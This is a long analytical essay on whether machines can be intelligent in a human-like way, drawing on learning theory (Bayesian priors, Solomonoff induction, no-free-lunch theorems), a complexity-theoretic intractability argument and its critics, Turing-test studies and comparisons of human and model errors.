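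The rows of the table also mix Marr's levels. The human column contains psychological descriptions, such as perceiving a situation, while much of the machine column contains mechanical ones, such as dividing text into tokens. Somebody could make two people look just as different by writing "understands the scene" for one and "converts light into nerve impulses" for the other. Tokenisation is only the first step in a language model's processing, and the question is whether the later steps deserve a psychological description.

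The formal part of the argument has a similar gap. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe text generation as a random walk on a graph whose points are tokens. Given the text so far, cₜ, the model draws the next token from a probability distribution:

wₜ₊₁ ~ P(· | cₜ)

They infer that the system forms no beliefs and that what looks like a conclusion is only the end of a path. The formula is accurate, but it doesn't describe how the system arrives at P. The same formula could describe a person at a keyboard, since at each point there is some probability that they will type a given word next. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible contexts of 300 tokens, as many as the conversations in Block's estimate. No network can store a distribution for each context, so it has to compute them, and the whole dispute is about that computation.

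The fault lines add detail to the definitional claim by listing features that a description of human-like intelligence might include. They also give reasons to treat a model's confident sentence as weaker evidence of good judgement than a person's. They support the practical claim least, since the paper itself says that models' outputs are becoming more like ours while the processes remain different.

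### "Just" prediction

Another letter in *Nature*, Alfredo Vannacci's *AI and the human mind* (2026), makes the simplest appeal to mechanism. Vannacci objects that Chen and his co-authors treat people and language models as two black boxes and judge both by their outputs. In his view, only the human mind is a black box. Engineers built the models and know that they work by statistically optimising token prediction. He argues that this principle already explains the models' behaviour, so there is no need to add intelligence to the explanation. To establish general intelligence in a machine, he says, one would need evidence that its known mechanism cannot fully explain its behaviour.

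No machine could count as intelligent if having a mechanical explanation ruled out intelligence. A physical mechanism accounts for everything a computer does, and if neuroscience succeeds, the same will be true of people. Nobody would then conclude that humans had never been intelligent. An explanation at one of Marr's levels does not usually rule out an explanation at another. The movement of electrons explains why a calculator displays 12, and so does the fact that it added 5 and 7. Likewise, "it predicted the next token" and "it worked out the answer" can both be true of the same event in a language model.

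Knowing a network's training objective is also different from knowing how the trained network works. Millière and Buckner call the inference from "trained to predict tokens" to "does nothing but predict tokens, so it cannot reason" the "redescription fallacy". They report an experiment in which researchers erased information about grammatical number from a model's internal activity. The model then became worse at matching verbs to their subjects, so it had been using that information. The description "it predicts the next word" was true of the model before and after the experiment, but it omits the fact that the network kept track of singular and plural.

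Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, use the name "Justaism" for arguments that dismiss a model as "just" something simple without saying what capacity is missing. They parody "just a next-token predictor" by calling humans "just next-child producers", much as Alexander did when he compared training to evolution. They consider the view that cognition is by definition human logically valid but too restrictive, arguing that biologists learned a great deal by extending concepts such as emotion and self-awareness to other animals. Their argument does not affect the definitional claim about *human-like* intelligence, because they explicitly defend only the possibility of cognition in general.

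Vannacci's letter is partly right, because a low-level explanation does sometimes rule out a higher-level one. Anyone who reads the two hundred lines of Weizenbaum's program can see that it contains a ranking of key words and some stock replies, and that nothing in it could amount to understanding a remark about a father. But we can rule out understanding here because of what the mechanism contains, not merely because there is one. A parallel argument about language models would have to show what their weights compute and why that falls short of understanding. Of the three claims, the letter supports at most the evidential one, since an available alternative explanation weakens an inference from behaviour.

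### Origin and process as evidence

Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, defends the evidential claim more carefully in a comment at Daily Nous. He first uses the lookup table to show that outputs do not define intelligence. He then responds to the complaint that it is biased to treat people and machines differently, arguing that an inference to the best explanation should use all the available information. That includes whether an answer came from an unassisted human brain or from a machine that was built by a large team of engineers and never grew up or went to school.

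His analogy is fruit in a grocery shop. Shoppers can tell at a glance that something grew on a tree, but a sensible person would stop trusting a glance after learning that many people had spent a long time making convincing imitations. Bayes' theorem shows how large the effect can be. If K is what the observer knows about where the thing came from, the odds that it is intelligent after some behaviour B are

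P(I | B, K) / P(not I | B, K) = [P(I | K) / P(not I | K)] × [P(B | I, K) / P(B | not I, K)]

Knowing the origin of something can change both factors on the right. Suppose that real apples always pass a quick look and imitations pass nine times in ten. In a shop where one apple in 10,000 is an imitation, an apple that looks right has a probability of more than 99.99 per cent of being real. In a film studio's store room where half are imitations, the probability is only about 53 per cent, because imitations are more common there and not because anyone is prejudiced against them.

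The formula also shows that evidence from behaviour can outweigh a doubtful origin. If an observer starts at a thousand to one against intelligence, and a machine passes ten independent tests that an intelligent system is three times as likely to pass as an unintelligent one, the odds become 3¹⁰ to 1,000, or about 59 to one in favour. This calculation requires the tests to be independent. If a model saw similar problems in training, that exposure may explain all ten successes, and the later tests then add little.

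Another reader asked Maudlin whether a system very different from humans might produce results so good that he would count it as intelligent on that basis alone. He answered "No, of course not" and pointed again to the lookup table. His argument doesn't support so strong a conclusion. The table shows that output can never logically guarantee intelligence, but output could still be overwhelming evidence of it, and Shieber's reasoning rules out the table as an alternative explanation for physically possible machines. Maudlin adds that language models prove that an unintelligent system with generally good outputs can be smaller than the universe, but this assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is the question at issue.

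He also says that we understand intelligence first through what we do, and attribute it to others when we think they do something "appropriately similar". This is close to the definitional claim, and he applies it to intelligence in general. Much of his view depends on what makes a similarity appropriate. Maudlin would more readily accept intelligence in a silicon-based alien than in a computer, because the alien would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did. But an evolved alien could have a statistical learning model quite unlike ours. A better reason to take the alien's behaviour as evidence of intelligence is that it never trained on billions of pages of human writing, so it would have had no human answers to copy.

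## What learning theory proves about learners with different assumptions

An alien, a child and a language model would all begin learning from different assumptions. Whether enough experience would make their predictions agree is partly a mathematical question. Some theorems show that learners with different priors come to agree, and others show that they can disagree indefinitely. What these theorems imply about machine intelligence depends largely on whether their conditions hold.

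### The number game

In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, the psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum studied a game small enough to work out by hand. A short computer program accepts some of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 and rejects the rest. The learner sees a few accepted numbers that the program picks at random, such as 16, 8, 2 and 64, and has to judge which others it would accept.

"Powers of two" fits these examples and has 6 members (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64). "Even numbers" also fits and has 50. If the program accepts only powers of two, each example had a probability of 1/6. If it accepts all even numbers, each had a probability of 1/50. Writing X for the four examples, Bayes' rule gives

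P(powers | X) / P(evens | X) = [P(powers) / P(evens)] × (1/6)⁴ / (1/50)⁴

The likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the examples favour powers of two over even numbers, is (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800. Four powers of two in a row would be a strange coincidence if every even number were equally likely to appear. Among the hypotheses that fit the examples, smaller ones have higher likelihoods than larger ones, and their advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples. Tenenbaum calls this the size principle.

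A learner that starts at 100 to 1 against powers of two ends at about 48 to 1 in favour, while one that starts at a million to 1 against is still at about 207 to 1 against. Both are certain that the program accepts 32, because 32 belongs to both sets, and a tester who asked only about powers of two would find no difference between them. But the first learner puts the probability that the program accepts 10 at about 2 per cent, and the second puts it at more than 99 per cent.

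Seven examples would persuade both learners, because (50/6)⁷ is about 2.8 million. This assumes that the program can pick the same number more than once, since the range contains only six powers of two.

In Tenenbaum's experiment, eight people played the game and rated how likely the program was to accept each of 30 test numbers. After seeing only the number 16, they gave most numbers fairly similar ratings, though they rated 8 somewhat higher than 9 and 17 somewhat higher than 87. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they gave powers of two ratings close to 1 and everything else ratings close to 0. After seeing 16, 23, 19 and 20, which follow no simple rule, they accepted nearby numbers and became doubtful about numbers two or three outside the range.

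Tenenbaum's model reproduced this pattern by averaging the predictions of 5,083 hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities. It gave half of the prior probability to mathematical properties, such as being odd or a multiple of ten, and half to ranges of consecutive numbers. The model accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in people's ratings. He found something similar when people learned new words. After seeing one toy animal called a "blicket", they applied the word loosely, but after three examples of the same kind, they limited it to the narrowest category that fitted.

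The prior matters more in this game than the comparison with even numbers suggests. Tenenbaum mentions the rule "all powers of two, except 32 or 4", which fits the examples and has only four members. The examples are therefore (6/4)⁴, or about five, times as likely under this rule as under "powers of two", which has six. People don't consider this rule, and it isn't among the model's 5,083 hypotheses. A machine that gave the two rules equal prior probability and applied Bayes' rule correctly would favour the strange one and reject 32.

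Learners also need an assumption about where their examples come from. Tenenbaum tested a version of the model that checked only whether a hypothesis was consistent with the examples and ignored how many numbers it included. The likelihood ratio between powers of two and even numbers is always 1 in that version, so a thousand powers of two in a row would not change the odds. It accounted for only 74 per cent of the variation, mainly because it did not narrow its guesses as examples accumulated. Two learners with identical priors can therefore draw different conclusions if one assumes random sampling and the other does not.

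### When different priors stop mattering

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that this kind of agreement is not special to simple games. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture, explains their theorem. Two observers watch the same endless stream of data. They start with different probability assignments, P and Q, over everything that the stream might contain. The theorem requires what mathematicians call absolute continuity, which here means that Q must give probability zero to every event to which P gives probability zero. Then

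supₐ |P(A | x₁, …, xₙ) − Q(A | x₁, …, xₙ)| → 0 as n → ∞

with probability 1 according to Q. The expression on the left is the largest disagreement between the observers about any event A, including events that concern the whole future of the stream. If Q is the true process that generates the data, an observer who has not ruled out anything that could really happen will eventually predict as well as somebody who knew the truth from the start. If the condition also holds in the other direction, both observers can be certain that they will come to agree.

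The theorem strongly supports the view that a machine could match human predictions without human assumptions, since the two priors need to overlap only in what they treat as possible. But it sets no limit on how many examples the observers might need. They might need only seven, or more than anyone will ever collect.

Ray Solomonoff's universal prior comes with a limit on the cost of starting from the wrong assumptions. As Muhlstein (2020), in *The Relativity of Induction*, explains, Solomonoff gave each hypothesis a prior probability that falls with the length of the shortest program that generates it. The program must be in a universal language, one that can express every computable process. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter later used the same weighting in a measure of intelligence. If K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for a process μ, the learner gives that process a weight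 of about 2^(−K(μ)). Its overall prediction M is a weighted sum over all the processes, so it can't be smaller than any one term:

M(x₁, …, xₙ) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) × μ(x₁, …, xₙ)

Taking logarithms gives

−log₂ M(x₁, …, xₙ) ≤ −log₂ μ(x₁, …, xₙ) + K(μ)

The left side is the learner's total prediction loss, the kind of loss developers reduce when they train a language model. If μ is the true process, the learner loses at most K(μ) bits more than a predictor that knew μ from the start, however long the stream continues.

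By the same reasoning, a learner whose prior gives the truth any positive weight w has an extra loss of at most log₂(1/w) bits. For the million-to-one learner in the number game, that limit is about 20 bits. While it still favors even numbers, it loses log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits, on each example, whereas a learner that knew the rule would lose log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. The difference is about 3 bits per example, so the extra loss would reach 20 bits during the seventh example, which is the one that leads the learner to favor the true rule.

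The size of this loss matters more for a child than for a language model. Suppose, for illustration, that the shortest program for how people write is ten billion bits long. An ideal learner's extra loss would then average at most 0.0003 bits per token over the 33 trillion tokens in DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training data, which is negligible. Over the 100 million words that a child meets by age 13, the limit would be 100 bits per word. That limit guarantees nothing, because guessing evenly among 100,000 words would give a loss of only about 17 bits per word. An ideal learner with as much data as a language model could therefore do without human assumptions that it might badly need if it had only as much data as a child.

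No actual system is an ideal learner of this kind. Solomonoff's method would have to consider every possible program, including programs that run forever without producing a result, so no computer can carry it out exactly. The bound does not carry over to gradient descent on a network of fixed size, although networks may approximate some of the ideal learner's behaviour.

### Where the guarantees fail

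The length of a program depends on the programming language, but the invariance theorem limits how much. Adding a translator to the front of a program in one universal language turns it into a program in another, so the shortest programs for the same data in the two languages never differ in length by more than a constant. The constant does not grow with the data, but it may be large. A difference of only 20 bits changes a hypothesis's prior probability by a factor of about a million, so the million-to-one learner may be using a language in which "powers of two" is awkward to express.

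Muhlstein shows that, for any finite set of data and any finite set of hypotheses that fit it, one can construct a universal language that ranks those hypotheses in any order. He also argues that no language is simplest in itself, because each is simplest when the others are measured against it. Simplicity therefore doesn't provide a neutral prior that people and machines would both have to adopt. However, the most extreme of these languages are contrived, and if a short translator connects two languages, large amounts of data will overcome the difference between them.

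A learner that has ruled out the truth can't learn it from any amount of data, because under Bayes' rule a prior probability of zero stays at zero. For example, a learner that gives "powers of two" no probability will never accept it, even after a million examples. Muhlstein distinguishes general models, which give every describable hypothesis some probability, from special models, which exclude some, and he places effectively all current machine-learning models in the special group. How much this matters depends on what a model excludes, since a large network may approximate a rule closely enough even if it can't represent the rule exactly.

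The guarantees also cover only the kind of data the learner keeps receiving. Suppose the program in the number game also handles larger numbers, but the examples never go above 100. "Powers of two" and "powers of two up to 100, then multiples of ten" both assign the same probability to any given example. The likelihood ratio between them stays at 1, so a learner's opinion about 128 depends entirely on its prior, and two learners could agree perfectly about every future example and still disagree about 128.

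The Blackwell–Dubins theorem concerns two observers who see the same stream of data. People and language models see different data, so the theorem does not guarantee that they will come to agree. They still might, because the text that a model receives carries a great deal of information about the world that people live in.

### No free lunch

In 1996 David Wolpert published a theorem showing that every learning method does equally well on cases outside its training data, if we average over all the rules that might be true and give each the same weight. This seems to make all learning impossible. Such results are called "no free lunch" theorems because no method is best overall.

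The number game shows why the theorem is true. A program that accepts or rejects each number from 1 to 100 could do so in 2¹⁰⁰ ways. Suppose the learner knows that the program accepts 16, 8, 2 and 64, but not how anyone chose those examples. That leaves 2⁹⁶ possible programs. Exactly half of them accept 32, and half accept 87. Averaged over all of them, a learner that expects 32 does no better than one that expects 87, and a learner that always predicts the opposite of what a person would predict does as well as the person.

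The conclusion depends on treating all 2¹⁰⁰ lists of numbers as equally likely, which amounts to assuming that the cases we have seen tell us nothing about the ones we haven't. Nearly all of these lists have no pattern. There are fewer than 2⁵¹ computer programs of 50 bits or less, so at most about one list in 560 trillion can be generated by a program that short. The uniform average therefore mostly reflects lists that a learner could only memorise number by number.

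Micah Goldblum and colleagues reply in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) that the problems people want machines to solve share a great deal of structure, and that the inductive biases of neural networks suit that structure well. They also cite results on universal learners, which show that a preference for simple rules is enough for learning when the data have a simple pattern. On their account, Wolpert's theorem need not restrict machine learning in practice, because its relevance depends on which problems occur.

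Their reply convincingly answers the claim that machines can't generalise, but it doesn't show that machines generalise as people do. Muhlstein's result about languages shows that two learners can both prefer simple rules and still disagree about which of two rules is simpler. Researchers can test whether people and machines disagree in this way by comparing their errors in experiments and by trying to train human priors into networks.

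Wolpert's theorem gives no special status to the human prior either. Averaged over all possible rules, people do no better than a machine or random guessing. People learn successfully because their biases fit the world they live in, and a machine's different biases may fit that world too. The theorem shows that every successful learner needs a suitable bias.

### Equal scores and different rules

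A bias that suits one set of conditions may be a poor one for another. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues described a training procedure as underspecified when it can produce many models that perform equally well on test data from the training conditions (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2020). They found that such models can behave very differently in new conditions, even when they share the same design and training data and differ only in their random starting weights.

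A model with two weights shows how this happens. Suppose it has to recognise a disease from a chest scan, and it predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is 1 if the lung has a shadow and x₂ is 1 if the scan carries the label of a specialist ward. Otherwise, each is 0. In the training hospital, every patient with the disease has both the shadow and the label, and every other patient has neither. The correct answer therefore always equals both x₁ and x₂, so any pair of weights that adds up to 1 makes no errors on these patients.

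Gradient descent changes the two weights by the same amount at every step, because x₁ and x₂ are always equal, so the difference between the weights never changes. If w₁ started 0.8 above w₂, training ends with w₁ = 0.9 and w₂ = 0.1. If it started 0.8 below, training ends with the values reversed. The two resulting models agree on every patient in the training hospital, but for a patient from another hospital with a shadow and no label, one gives the disease a score of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1. More patients from the training hospital would never correct the mistake, but a few patients with a shadow and no label would correct it quickly.

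This is good evidence for the evidential claim, since a test score from familiar conditions does not show which rule produced it. It gives less support to the practical claim. The two models disagree because the shadow and the label always went together in their data, and an engineer can often collect data in which they do not. The models also have the same design and objective, so they can disagree in new conditions without any deep difference in how they learn. A surprising failure therefore does not prove that a machine has a fundamentally different kind of mind.

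### A proof that human-like AI is intractable

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the strongest mathematical claim against machines in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that human thinking is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person exists in principle, but they argue that nobody can find it by machine learning in a realistic amount of time. They conclude that AI systems built in the next few decades will be "at best decoys", which may impress us without being anything like a human mind.

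Their argument uses an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under far better conditions than real engineers. She has perfect data, with no errors or irrelevant details, and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Each item of data pairs a situation s with something a person might do in it, b, and all the pairs come from a distribution D that describes human behaviour. She needs a program A, no longer than a fixed length, that satisfies

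Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, Bₛ is the set of those a person might show in situation s, and n measures how complex the situations are. For example, if a person might give 10 out of 1,000 possible replies, choosing at random succeeds 1 per cent of the time. Dr Ingenia's program has to beat this only by the margin ε(n), which may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. Her method doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as its probability of success also shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

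The proof that even this is too hard works by reduction, which means showing that a solution to one problem would also solve another that is known to be hard. The hard problem here is called Perfect-vs-Chance. Somebody supplies a source of examples, each with a yes-or-no answer, and promises that one of two things is true. Either a short, efficient program predicts every answer, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to find out which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that problems of this kind are NP-hard, so an efficient general solution would also solve a huge class of problems for which nobody has an efficient method. The reduction then runs as follows:

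1. Assume that Dr Ingenia has an efficient method for learning human-like behaviour.
2. Give the method examples from a Perfect-vs-Chance problem, as if the questions were situations and the answers were human behaviour.
3. Test the resulting program on new examples.
4. If it does noticeably better than guessing, a perfect program must exist. If repeated attempts fail, no such program exists.

Dr Ingenia could then solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently. Since almost all computer scientists believe that to be impossible, her method can't exist.

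The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects to the second step. A method that learns from human behaviour only has to work on data from human behaviour, but Perfect-vs-Chance can use any source of examples that a computer can sample efficiently. Nothing guarantees that a method suited to people will work on all such sources. In their appendix, van Rooij and colleagues require the method to learn "regardless of the distribution". The proof can work with that requirement, but it then concerns learning from arbitrary data, and computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some efficiently computable functions are too hard to learn from examples.

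Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. Chess players make legal moves, and English speakers rarely produce random strings of letters. Guerzhoy compares the mistake of treating behaviour as arbitrary to arguing that a logic puzzle must be hard because its general class is hard, when many puzzles in that class have a structure that makes them easy.

He also points out that the proof doesn't depend on any fact about people. If we replace "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs, the same steps "prove" that no machine can learn to label the photographs, which neural networks have done for more than a decade. A defender could object that ImageNet has a fixed size, while intractability concerns how difficulty grows as problems get larger. Guerzhoy's other example avoids this objection, because a program can easily learn to tell whether an image's average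 brightness is above or below a certain value, however large the image is, and the proof would apply to that task too.

A better version of the proof might rely on some part of human behaviour that really is too hard to learn. People can follow complicated procedures, and some of these, such as secure encryption, produce results that no efficient learner can predict from examples. Guerzhoy doubts that this would establish the conclusion. People have limited working memory, so they do long calculations on paper, and data that included the written steps might make the task much easier. If the data left out a secret key, neither a machine nor another person could predict the encrypted message, so the machine's failure would not show that it lacked a human ability.

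Guerzhoy thinks that anyone who wants to prove that machines can't learn human behaviour must define "human-like" precisely and take inductive biases into account, since a bias that suits the data can make an otherwise hopeless search practical. He doesn't claim to have proved that machines can learn it. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), he also states other objections precisely, and many that appear to be about what a network could ever represent turn out to be about what it can learn from a feasible amount of data. One example is LeCun's argument that language models lack a model of the world. A large enough network could contain such a model, so the open question is whether training on text would produce it.

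Guerzhoy's objection succeeds, but even if it failed, the proof would give poor support to the argument about human learning. The proof covers every learning method, so it would also rule out a machine that had exactly the human prior and learned from exactly the human data. Children learn human behaviour within a few years, with limited brains and limited experience, so at least one suitable inductive bias exists, although evolution took a very long time to produce it. The practical claim needs a proof that only biases close to the human one will work, and none of these theorems provides it.

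### How general is human intelligence?

In December 2025 two prominent AI researchers disagreed in public about whether human intelligence is general. Yann LeCun, Meta's outgoing chief AI scientist, said on a podcast that the idea of general intelligence was "complete BS". Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025) quotes him as saying that our sense of being general is "simply an illusion", because we can only consider the problems we can think of, and there are many we can't imagine. He had made the point more mildly in a talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI*, where he called human intelligence "quite specialized" and said that Meta preferred the name Advanced Machine Intelligence for its goal.

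The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Hassabis accepted that, because of the no-free-lunch theorem, any finite system must specialise to some degree in the kind of data it learns from. But he argued that brains and large AI models are approximate Turing machines, the idealised computers that can carry out any computation, and so could in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

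They also disagreed about chess. LeCun said that people are bad at it because they don't have enough memory to search through the possible moves. Hassabis found it more remarkable that people had invented chess, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

Hassabis's and LeCun's positions conflict less than their wording suggests. In the number game, a person with pencil and paper could apply any of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible rules if somebody wrote it down, which is roughly what Hassabis means by generality. But neither a person nor a machine could learn most of those rules from a few examples, because most have no pattern to find, and this is close to LeCun's point. Hassabis's condition that the system must have enough data is also demanding. Solomonoff's bound shows that the amount needed depends on how far the learner's starting assumptions are from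 the truth, and a Turing machine can start from very bad assumptions.

Neither position supports the definitional claim. LeCun denies that human intelligence is general, but he describes intelligence as predicting the consequences of actions and using the predictions to plan, which a machine could do with quite different biases. If he is right, the practical claim is somewhat stronger, because a machine that specialised in other problems might match people on many tasks and still differ from them on others. LeCun's remark about imagination also applies to the tests. People write most of the problems used to compare them with machines, so those problems come from the small part of the possible range that human biases make easy to think of. A machine could do well on all of them and still differ from people on problems nobody thought to include.

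## Behavioural experiments that compare human and machine errors

Psychologists and computer scientists give people and machines the same tasks and look for differences in what they do. Turing's test is the crudest of these comparisons because its only result is a judgement about which of the two is the person.

### Passing for human

*Who are you?* (2026) points out that the five minutes of questioning and the 70 per cent figure in Turing's paper are part of a forecast about machines around the year 2000, not part of the test itself. It also describes a game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a machine and guessed which it was. They were right in 68 per cent of games overall, but in only 60 per cent of games against a machine.

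Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, had judges talk to one partner for five minutes. They judged GPT-4 to be human 54 per cent of the time, less often than real people (67 per cent) but more often than ELIZA, Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist (22 per cent).

In the three-party version of the Turing test, the judge talks to a person and a machine at once and has to decide which is human. This is harder for the machine, because the judge can compare it directly with a real person and knows that exactly one of the two is human. Judges had caught older language models in more than 90 per cent of such games. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, tested newer models. Their 284 participants, who were San Diego undergraduates and online workers, took turns as judges and as human witnesses.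 After exclusions, there were 1,023 games of up to five minutes.

Each language model received one of two prompts. The basic prompt told it that it was taking part in a Turing test and should convince the judge that it was human. It also included some recent news. The persona prompt also told the model to play a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table shows how often judges picked the machine as the human. Jones and Bergen later ran 396 games of 15 minutes each, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5.

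| Machine | Prompt | 5-minute games | 15-minute games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 | Persona | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Basic | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 | Basic | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | None | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | Basic | 21% | not tested |

A perfect imitation of the human witnesses would win half of its games. GPT-4.5 with the persona won 73 per cent, so a judge who reversed every verdict would have been right 73 per cent of the time. The model's behaviour therefore differed from that of the human witnesses, and was closer to what judges expected of a person. Jones and Bergen acknowledge this and reply that people vary too, so some would win most of their games against others.

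The judges rarely tested the abilities that Turing had in mind. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. The reasons they gave for their verdicts were most often about linguistic style. Some chose ELIZA as the human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful, perhaps because the training text describes both so often. Few judges typed nonsense or tried to override the model's instructions, but those who did were the most accurate.

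Simple tricks could explain the models' success if the judges rely on superficial signs. Jones and Bergen argue that tricks can't explain it, since the machine has to seem more human than a real person, but tricks could achieve that with such judges. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) found that judges in Finland did rely on superficial signs. The researchers expected ChatGPT 5.2 to struggle in Finnish, which has relatively little training text and a wide gap between its formal and colloquial forms. But of 36 judges who played in May 2026, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. When judges relied on linguistic cues, above all colloquial Finnish, the share of wrong verdicts was 35 percentage points higher than the share of right ones.

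The Finnish study counted the model as passing if the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance, and a small sample makes passing easier. With 33 firm verdicts, the judges' true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 34 to 69 per cent. The judges' expertise matters too. Segersven and Henttonen mention an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model had the slang and the facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) reports that in a group version of the Turing test, with 17 people and 19 models, participants still sometimes mistook models for humans.

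Judges can fail to tell people and machines apart either because the answers are alike or because the judges miss the difference. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) separated these explanations. People and language models answered questions about short stories involving deception, irony or misunderstanding, and judges then saw one human answer and one machine answer in succession. Human judges (3,824 across all the experiments) found GPT-5's answers harder to spot than GPT-4's. Their sensitivity, where zero means chance, fell from 1.36 with GPT-4 to 0.77 with GPT-5 when they had to pick the machine's answer, and from 1.10 to 0.27 when they had to pick the person's.

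A simple statistical classifier, however, separated human answers from GPT-5's with 92.5 per cent accuracy, down from 98.3 per cent for GPT-4. GPT-5 was also a much better judge than people, with a sensitivity of about 2 on both tasks. The human judges had therefore missed most of the evidence that the answers differed. But the classifier used features such as typing errors, punctuation and redundancy, and a model could probably learn to make more typing errors without reasoning any differently about the stories.

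These tests refute the practical claim for short conversations between strangers, if "matching" means satisfying an ordinary judge. They show much less about how the machines generalise, because a judge's verdict depends on the judge's beliefs about machines as well as on what the machine did.

### Why errors reveal more than scores

Suppose that two learners each answer 100 questions and get 80 right. They may have missed the same 20 questions or 20 different ones. If their mistakes were independent, we would expect both to be right on 64 questions and both to be wrong on four, so their results would match on 68. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

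κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If they missed the same 20 questions, they agree on all 100 and κ is (1 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 1. If their mistakes never overlapped, they agree on only 60 and κ is (0.60 − 0.68) / 0.32 = −0.25, although each has an accuracy of 80% in both cases.

As the number game showed, learners with very different priors can give the same right answer. A wrong answer is often better evidence of how the learner reached it. A child who says "goed" has probably not heard it from an adult, and the mistake shows that the child is adding "-ed" to form the past tense. When two learners get the same questions wrong, those questions may simply be hard for everyone. It is stronger evidence that they reach answers in similar ways if they give the same wrong answer to a question with many possible wrong answers.

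In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish human-like behaviour from human-level performance. A human-like system must make the kinds of mistakes people make, be unsure about similar things and vary in its answers as they do. A system with lower scores can therefore be more human-like than one with higher scores.

Earlier work on neural networks had shown that scores can be misleading. In *A neural network walks into a lab*, Ma and Peters (2020) describe networks that played Atari games as well as people or better but failed badly when objects on the screen moved by a few pixels. They recommend comparing much more than accuracy, including how long each answer takes and how performance changes during learning. Frank's study of word learning compared changes during learning. The number of tokens a language model uses to write out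 its reasoning is roughly equivalent to reaction time.

### Ciphers and probable answers

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "cat" becomes "png". Decoding it means moving every letter back by 13. The right answer does not depend on how common the decoded words are in ordinary writing.

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues asked what habits language models might acquire from training on next-token prediction. They predicted, among other things, that the models would be more accurate when the answer was a probable piece of text, even on tasks where probability is irrelevant. They tested ciphers partly because enciphered text is rare in ordinary writing, so the models would make enough mistakes to study. Accuracy varied substantially with the probability of the task and the example.

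Bayes' theorem shows how such a habit could produce errors. If x is the enciphered message and y a possible answer, then

P(y | x) ∝ P(x | y) P(y)

For a learner that decodes perfectly, P(x | y) is zero for every wrong answer, so the prior P(y) has no effect. But suppose the learner is unsure about some letters. The letters favour the correct but unusual word over a common one by nine to one, while the learner's experience of text favours the common word by 100 to one. The combined odds are about 11 to one for the common word, so the learner wrongly chooses it. This is only an illustration, and a network might produce the same errors in another way.

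Probability similarly influences people when they read bad handwriting, so its influence isn't alien to human thinking. It would be more surprising if it affected a careful person who had a pencil and could see every letter clearly. Comparing the model with people would require data from people decoding the same messages under the same conditions, since a model's errors alone can't show that a person would do better.

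Reasoning models made it possible to test whether different training would remove the habit. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, learned through reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) reports that o1's accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable answers to 92 per cent for the most probable, although the task was formally the same. The same pattern appeared when o1 decoded Pig Latin, reversed lists of words and swapped certain words with the ones before them. It often did better than earlier models, especially at swapping words, but it tended to use more tokens when the answer was improbable. The extra tokens suggest that the difficulty affected o1's reasoning as well as its final answers.

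These results are some of the best behavioural evidence that a learner's objective still affects its later behaviour, because the researchers derived the prediction from the objective before they ran the tests, and the effect survived a large change in training. The results also support the evidential claim, because decoding a common sentence is weaker evidence that a model can apply the cipher's rule to any sentence than decoding a rare one. They don't show that the effect is permanent. The figures for o1, a 2024 model, can't be applied to 2026 models, and a model that writes and runs a short decoding program need not make such errors. It is an open question whether current models still show the effect when they work without a program.

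### Rules and matched statistics

Comparing easy and hard examples does not show what a learner has learned from them. A network that does well on symmetrical patterns may have learned symmetry, or it may have learned which colours tend to appear near each other in them. Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities in an experiment published in 2023 as *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning*.

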